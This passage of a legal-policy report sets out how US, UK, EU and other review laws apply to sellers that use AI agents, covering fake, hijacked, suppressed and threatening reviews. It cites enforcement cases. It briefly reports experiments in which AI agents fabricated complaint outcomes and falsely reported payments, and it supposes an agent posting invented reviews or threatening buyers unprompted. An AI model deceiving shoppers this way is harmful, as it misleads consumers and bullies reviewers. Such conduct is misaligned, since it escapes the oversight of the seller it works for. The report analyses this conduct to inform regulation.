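| Replying falsely | The rule bans only some public accusations | Knew the accusation was false, or was reckless | General deception law |

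To win a penalty in the US, the FTC must prove the violation and also show that the seller actually knew the practice was deceptive and banned, or that the circumstances fairly implied this knowledge. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) gives the maximum as $53,088 per violation. If each fake review counts as one violation, the eight that would raise the rating of the importer's kettle by a tenth of a star could bring a penalty of up to $424,704. Courts decide how to count violations and can set much lower amounts. If the FTC caught one such seller in 10,000, the average penalty across all such sellers would be at most about $42, less than half of what eight reviews based on faked orders cost in the earlier example.

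In Britain, the CMA can fine a business up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, without going to court. EU fines vary by country, but when several countries pursue an infringement together, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's turnover in those countries.

### Writing or buying fake reviews

The US rule bans a business from creating a review that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product or what their experience was. Its operative text doesn't mention AI. A review from a buyer whom the importer's agent made up is therefore illegal whether a person or an AI wrote it. A real buyer can still use a chatbot to tidy up an honest complaint.

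A seller who buys reviews has no general duty to investigate each one, but can't ignore obvious warning signs. The FTC's examples include reviews that arrive too soon after the purchase, arrive in large numbers within a short time, or describe the wrong product. An agent that buys reviews from a broker could check for all of these signs in seconds. No court has yet decided whether a business "should have known" whatever its agent could easily have found out.

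The rule also affects how an agent asks for reviews. A message to every recent buyer is a "generalized solicitation", and the seller isn't responsible under the purchasing clause if some of the resulting reviews are false. The seller loses that exemption if the agent messages only the buyers who sound happy.

Sellers may pay for reviews, but they may not make payment depend, even implicitly, on whether the review is positive or negative. The FTC says it is risky to offer customers a discount for saying how much they "loved" a product, because they could reasonably conclude that only praise earns it. "Write a review and get 10% off" is acceptable. An agent told to sound warm and enthusiastic could easily write the unlawful kind of request.

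The same clause covers paying for bad reviews of a rival. The clause on buying fake reviews doesn't, because it is limited to reviews of the buyer's own business and products.

The EU blacklist bans traders from promoting products by submitting false reviews or commissioning another "legal or natural person" to submit them. An AI agent is neither, but a seller whose agent posts a fake review has presumably submitted it. Britain also bans paid reviews that hide the payment, so a British seller who offers the acceptable 10% discount would still have to make sure readers can tell the review was incentivized.

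Japan has brought cases under a 2023 ban on advertising disguised as independent opinion. The first, in June 2024, was against a Tokyo clinic that gave patients a discount on flu vaccinations for four- or five-star Google reviews. The clinic had to stop but didn't pay a fine, because the ban doesn't impose one for a first violation.

China allows fines of up to 2 million yuan for serious cases of false publicity, which includes faked sales and reviews. In 2017 a court in Hangzhou sentenced a man to more than five years in prison for running a platform where sellers traded fake orders.

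### The case against an AI review writer

Rytr sells an AI writing service that once had a "Testimonial & Review" feature. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the feature turned minimal input into detailed, genuine-sounding reviews, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. The agency said the feature's "likely only use" was to help people post fake reviews, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Rytr settled that December and accepted a ban on offering any service that generates reviews. Two commissioners dissented.

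A year later, the FTC set the settlement aside. By then it had only two members, both Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). One of them, the chairman Andrew Ferguson, had dissented in 2024. They gave their reasons in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*.

The commissioners found no basis for holding Rytr liable for supplying the means to deceive, even if such liability extends to suppliers who should know what their customers are doing. An honest reviewer could use the tool to produce a first draft and then edit it. The complaint didn't allege that Rytr knew of any unlawful use, or that anyone had published the reviews. Without published reviews, the agency also couldn't show that consumers were likely to suffer substantial injury. The commissioners added that the settlement burdened AI innovation, which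 the White House had told the FTC to avoid.

The missing evidence is a serious weakness in the original case, since the FTC could have searched for the generated reviews online. But the number of reviews the subscribers generated is hard to explain by honest use, because nobody has tens of thousands of experiences to review. A marketing agency might draft that many reviews for its clients' customers, but it wouldn't know what those customers had experienced. The FTC had also complained that the tool added details its users never supplied.

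The decision leaves the reviews rule in place, so a seller who posts a made-up review from such a tool still breaks it. It is less clear whether the toolmaker "creates" or "sells" the review under that rule, which wasn't yet in force when the FTC brought the case. British law is stricter because it also bans offering traders a service that facilitates fake reviews, though the CMA would still have to show that a general writing tool does this.

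### Moving reviews between products

The FTC left review hijacking out of the final rule. Its 2023 proposal would have banned reusing a review so that it appears to be about a "substantially different product", but commenters disputed that definition, and the FTC concluded that it couldn't resolve the dispute on the evidence it had collected. Section 465.3 of the final rule, where the ban would have been, is empty.

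A kettle is clearly a substantially different product from a spatula, but it is harder to say whether a glass kettle is substantially different from a steel one, or a vitamin tablet from the same vitamin in gummy form.

Hijacking can still be illegal as ordinary deception. In February 2023, before it had proposed the clause, the FTC brought its first case of this kind, against The Bountiful Company, which made Nature's Bounty and Sundown supplements. According to the FTC, Bountiful had Amazon list new supplements as variations of established ones, although they were different products. This made the new products appear to have more reviews and higher ratings than they had earned, and some displayed badges such as "#1 Best Seller". Bountiful paid $600,000 to settle.

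The missing clause matters mostly for penalties. The FTC normally can't seek a civil penalty for a first violation of the general ban on deception, though it can seek refunds if a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest. If the importer writes eight fake reviews, it faces a penalty of up to $424,704. If its agent moves the kettle to the spatula's page, so that the spatula's 600 real ratings count toward the kettle's, the importer faces an order to stop and perhaps refunds, even though the kettle's rating rises by almost half a star.

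European law probably has no such gap. The EU blacklist also bans "misrepresenting consumer reviews", which describes a kettle listing that displays a spatula's ratings. Britain bans publishing reviews in a misleading way.

### Suppressing negative reviews

The US rule bans a business from implying that its website shows most or all of the reviews it has received if it withholds some for being negative. The business doesn't have to publish every review. It may remove reviews for being abusive, irrelevant or clearly false, among other reasons, if it applies the same criteria to positive and negative reviews.

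Software can make equal treatment difficult. Suppose a shop uses a language model to remove abusive reviews, and the model wrongly removes 10% of one-star reviews but only 1% of five-star ones, because angry customers use harsher words. A product with 100 of each would keep 90 one-star and 99 five-star reviews, raising its average from 3.0 to 3.1 stars. The shop applies the same criterion to every review, but most of the errors remove complaints. It is unclear whether that violates the rule, though a shop that knew about the pattern and did nothing would have trouble defending itself.

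Cases so far have involved cruder filters. In 2022 the clothing retailer Fashion Nova paid $4.2 million over allegations that it had automatically published four- and five-star reviews and held back hundreds of thousands of lower ones. In 2023 the shoe seller Hey Dude paid $1.95 million for suppressing negative reviews and breaking shipping rules, the FTC reported.

The largest recent case is against Shein, the fast-fashion retailer. *Did you order from Shein?* (Richards, 2026) describes the FTC's complaint of 24 November 2026. The complaint alleges that Shein's system automatically approved four- and five-star reviews containing certain helpful words, while extra screening delayed or blocked lower-rated reviews with the same words. Shein also allegedly suppressed reviews from people who had returned their purchases and so had more reason than most to be dissatisfied.

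Shein has agreed to pay $100 million and stop these practices, if the court approves. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* that the company told the Associated Press the agreement is not an admission of liability and that it disagrees with parts of the FTC's account. The payment also covers late deliveries, poor customer service and unsupported claims about suppliers and cotton, so it doesn't show how much hiding reviews costs. Shein ships nearly a million packages a day to American customers, so the payment comes to about 27 cents for each package it sends them in a year.

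A business can also suppress reviews before anyone writes them. In 2018 an Australian court fined Meriton, which rents out serviced apartments, 3 million Australian dollars for altering the email addresses of guests it expected to complain, so that TripAdvisor's emails asking for reviews never reached them. An AI merchant could do much the same by not asking unhappy buyers for reviews.

### Britain's undertakings and open investigations

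In 2025 Google and Amazon each gave the CMA undertakings, or formal promises, to change how they operate. The CMA had investigated both under an older law, as TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews* notes. Under that law, it couldn't impose fines itself and had to go to court to enforce its view.

Google promised to improve its detection of fake reviews, put warnings on the profiles of British businesses that had used them to boost their ratings, and remove all of a repeat offender's reviews for six months or more. Amazon agreed to tackle fake reviews and hijacking, and may ban sellers who do either. A ban or a visible warning may worry a small seller more than a distant regulator does. But the promises depend on the companies' detection systems, which have trouble catching fake reviews posted by real people from real accounts.

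The CMA then turned to other businesses. It checked more than 100 review publishers and sent advisory letters to 54, of which 90% made changes, according to the CMA's *Fake and misleading reviews*. In March 2026 it opened its first investigations of reviews under the new law:

| Business | What the CMA is investigating |
|---|---|
| Autotrader and Feefo | Whether some one-star reviews went unpublished and didn't count towards ratings |
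| Just Eat | Whether its rating system inflated the scores of some restaurants and grocers |
| Dignity | Whether it asked staff to write positive reviews of its crematoria |
| Pasta Evangelists | Whether it offered customers undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews |

The CMA has not decided whether any of the companies broke the law. Fines can reach 10% of turnover, so based on 2024 turnover, Dignity could face a fine of about £33 million and Pasta Evangelists about £3.3 million.

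All five businesses were still under investigation on 14 October 2026. Emma Cochrane, who heads the CMA's consumer protection work, wrote that the CMA had settled seven cases since April and imposed more than £11.8 million in fines (Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*). Those seven cases were about online pricing, so by then nobody had paid a fine under the new law for a misleading review.

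British law also requires businesses that publish reviews to take "reasonable and proportionate steps" to keep fakes out. What that requires depends on the business's size and risk, as the law firm Cripps explains in *Fake reviews you could be fined even if innocent*. An importer that shows customer reviews on its own website would have this duty too.

### Threatening reviewers

The US rule bans physical threats, intimidation and groundless legal threats meant to prevent a review or have it removed. A legal threat is groundless if existing law doesn't support it, or if no evidence supports its factual claims and none is likely to emerge. The ban applies to anyone, including a software company or reputation consultant working for the seller.

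Suppose the importer's agent writes to the buyer with the leaking kettle: "Delete your review within 48 hours or we will sue you for $5,000." If the lid did leak, the importer has no claim, and the message violates the rule. A language model can write a convincing lawyer's letter in response to every one-star review, and few buyers would pay a lawyer to check whether the threat has any legal basis.

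The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that forbid customers to post honest reviews, charge them for doing so or make them hand over the rights to what they write. Offering a contract with such terms is illegal, even if the seller never enforces them. The FTC can seek the same civil penalties as for breaking one of its rules if it proves the seller acted with knowledge.

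One of the first cases, in 2019, involved the holiday-home company Shore to Please. A clause in its rental contract treated any review below five stars as negative and set damages of at least $25,000 for posting one. The FTC made the company remove it and tell customers the clause was void.

The act covers only standardized terms that customers have no real chance to negotiate. An AI merchant that settles complaints by chat may offer each buyer a differently worded deal, such as a refund in return for silence. The importer could argue that these are individual contracts. A court might reject this if the agent sets the same condition for every buyer and never drops it, but the act was written with printed forms in mind.

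In Europe, general consumer law bans aggressive practices, and regulators can consider whether a trader threatened action it couldn't legally take. The ban applies only if the practice affects a decision about buying, paying for or keeping a product, or about using a contractual right. It therefore covers a threat that makes a buyer give up a refund more clearly than one that only makes the buyer delete a review.

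### Replying falsely

The US rule covers a false reply only if it is a public accusation, made in response to a review, that aims to prevent a review or get one removed. The accuser must also have known that the accusation was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The FTC had proposed covering any "false accusation" made for that purpose, but narrowed the rule after trade associations raised concerns about free speech.

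The table applies the rule to replies that the importer's agent might write to the buyer whose kettle leaked.

| False reply | Does the reviews rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| "You never bought this kettle", posted publicly to get the review removed | Yes, if the importer knew better or was reckless |
| The same accusation in a private message | Not as a false accusation, but perhaps as intimidation |
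| "You overfilled the kettle", posted to reassure other shoppers | Probably not, because it doesn't aim to remove the review |
| "We have refunded your $40" | No, it accuses nobody |
| "This is the first complaint we've had" | No, it accuses nobody |

The last two are closer to what the agents in the experiments wrote. Wang and Ge's model made up accounts of how a hotel had handled a complaint, and Li and colleagues' vending agents falsely reported payments. A polite falsehood is also more likely than an accusation to convince other shoppers.

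These replies are still illegal under general deception law if they are likely to affect what consumers do. A shopper may buy the kettle because the seller seems to refund unhappy customers. The EU's ban on misleading actions lists complaint handling and after-sale assistance among a product's main characteristics, so it covers statements like "we have refunded your $40". A sham apology such as "we take this very seriously" is harder to challenge because it is so vague.

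The gap has different consequences in the United States and Britain. In the United States, a false reply normally carries no civil penalty for a first offence, while a fake review does. In Britain, the CMA can impose the same fines for any misleading action as for a practice that is banned outright, but it has to show that the reply was likely to affect an average consumer's decision. Adding false statements about refunds, investigations and earlier complaints to the lists of banned practices would fix both problems. A regulator could then check the reply against the seller's payment records or message logs, which is far easier than proving that whoever wrote a five-star review never used the product.

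### Whether enforcement has reached automated sellers

Regulators have acted against automated review systems for years. The FTC said Fashion Nova's and Shein's review filters worked automatically. In 2020 an Australian court fined ServiceSeeking, a site for hiring tradespeople, 600,000 Australian dollars over a feature that let businesses draft their own customer reviews. If the customer didn't respond to an email within three days, the site published the review anyway.

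The FTC's 2024 case against Sitejabber, a review platform, concerned ratings it had collected by surveying shoppers who hadn't yet received their orders. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC charges consumer review platform with misrepresenting product reviews* reports that one business's average would have been 2.19 stars without the reviews from these surveys. The proposed settlement required no payment.

In all of these cases, the software followed a fixed procedure that people had chosen. Cases about AI-written reviews are much rarer. Singapore's regulator has acted against a car-care business and a review broker, but people ran both schemes and decided to deceive. The case against Rytr was the main attempt to hold the supplier of an AI tool responsible. No regulator appears to have brought a case about an agent that faked, moved or answered reviews deceptively without being told to.

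The FTC has rarely enforced the reviews rule. By December 2025 it had alleged a violation in only one case, against a company called Growth Cave, and had sent warning letters to ten unnamed businesses, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The Growth Cave allegations concerned testimonials from people who hadn't disclosed that they worked for the company, a practice that doesn't require AI.

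The lack of AI cases doesn't show that AI merchants behave well, because regulators usually see the published review or reply, not the software behind it. They may also have no reason to mention AI in a complaint, since the review would be just as illegal if a person had written it.

An agent that acts alone would test the knowledge requirement for penalties. Suppose the importer tells its agent to raise the kettle's rating and never reads the log, and the agent posts 50 invented reviews. The importer has violated the US rule, because the ban on creating fake reviews applies even to a seller who doesn't know about them. To obtain a penalty, though, the FTC would have to prove that the importer knew, or that the circumstances fairly implied it. Fifty five-star reviews in a week when the kettle sold 20 units would be good evidence of knowledge, but two a month would not.

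The FTC considered a similar problem with people when a review platform asked whether a business should answer for a rogue employee who secretly obtains fake reviews. The FTC replied that it depends on the facts and that businesses should pay attention to red flags. It also declined to treat the lack of an oversight programme as a violation in itself. This gives a seller with an AI merchant an incentive not to read its log, because a seller who learns about fake reviews there risks a penalty by leaving them up, but may have a defence without that knowledge.

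Sellers in Britain have less to gain from not checking what their agents post, because the CMA can fine a business for fake reviews without proving intent. The FTC could reduce American sellers' incentive not to check by announcing that it will treat a seller who lets an agent post unread reviews or replies as having known what the agent would do, though a court would still have to agree.
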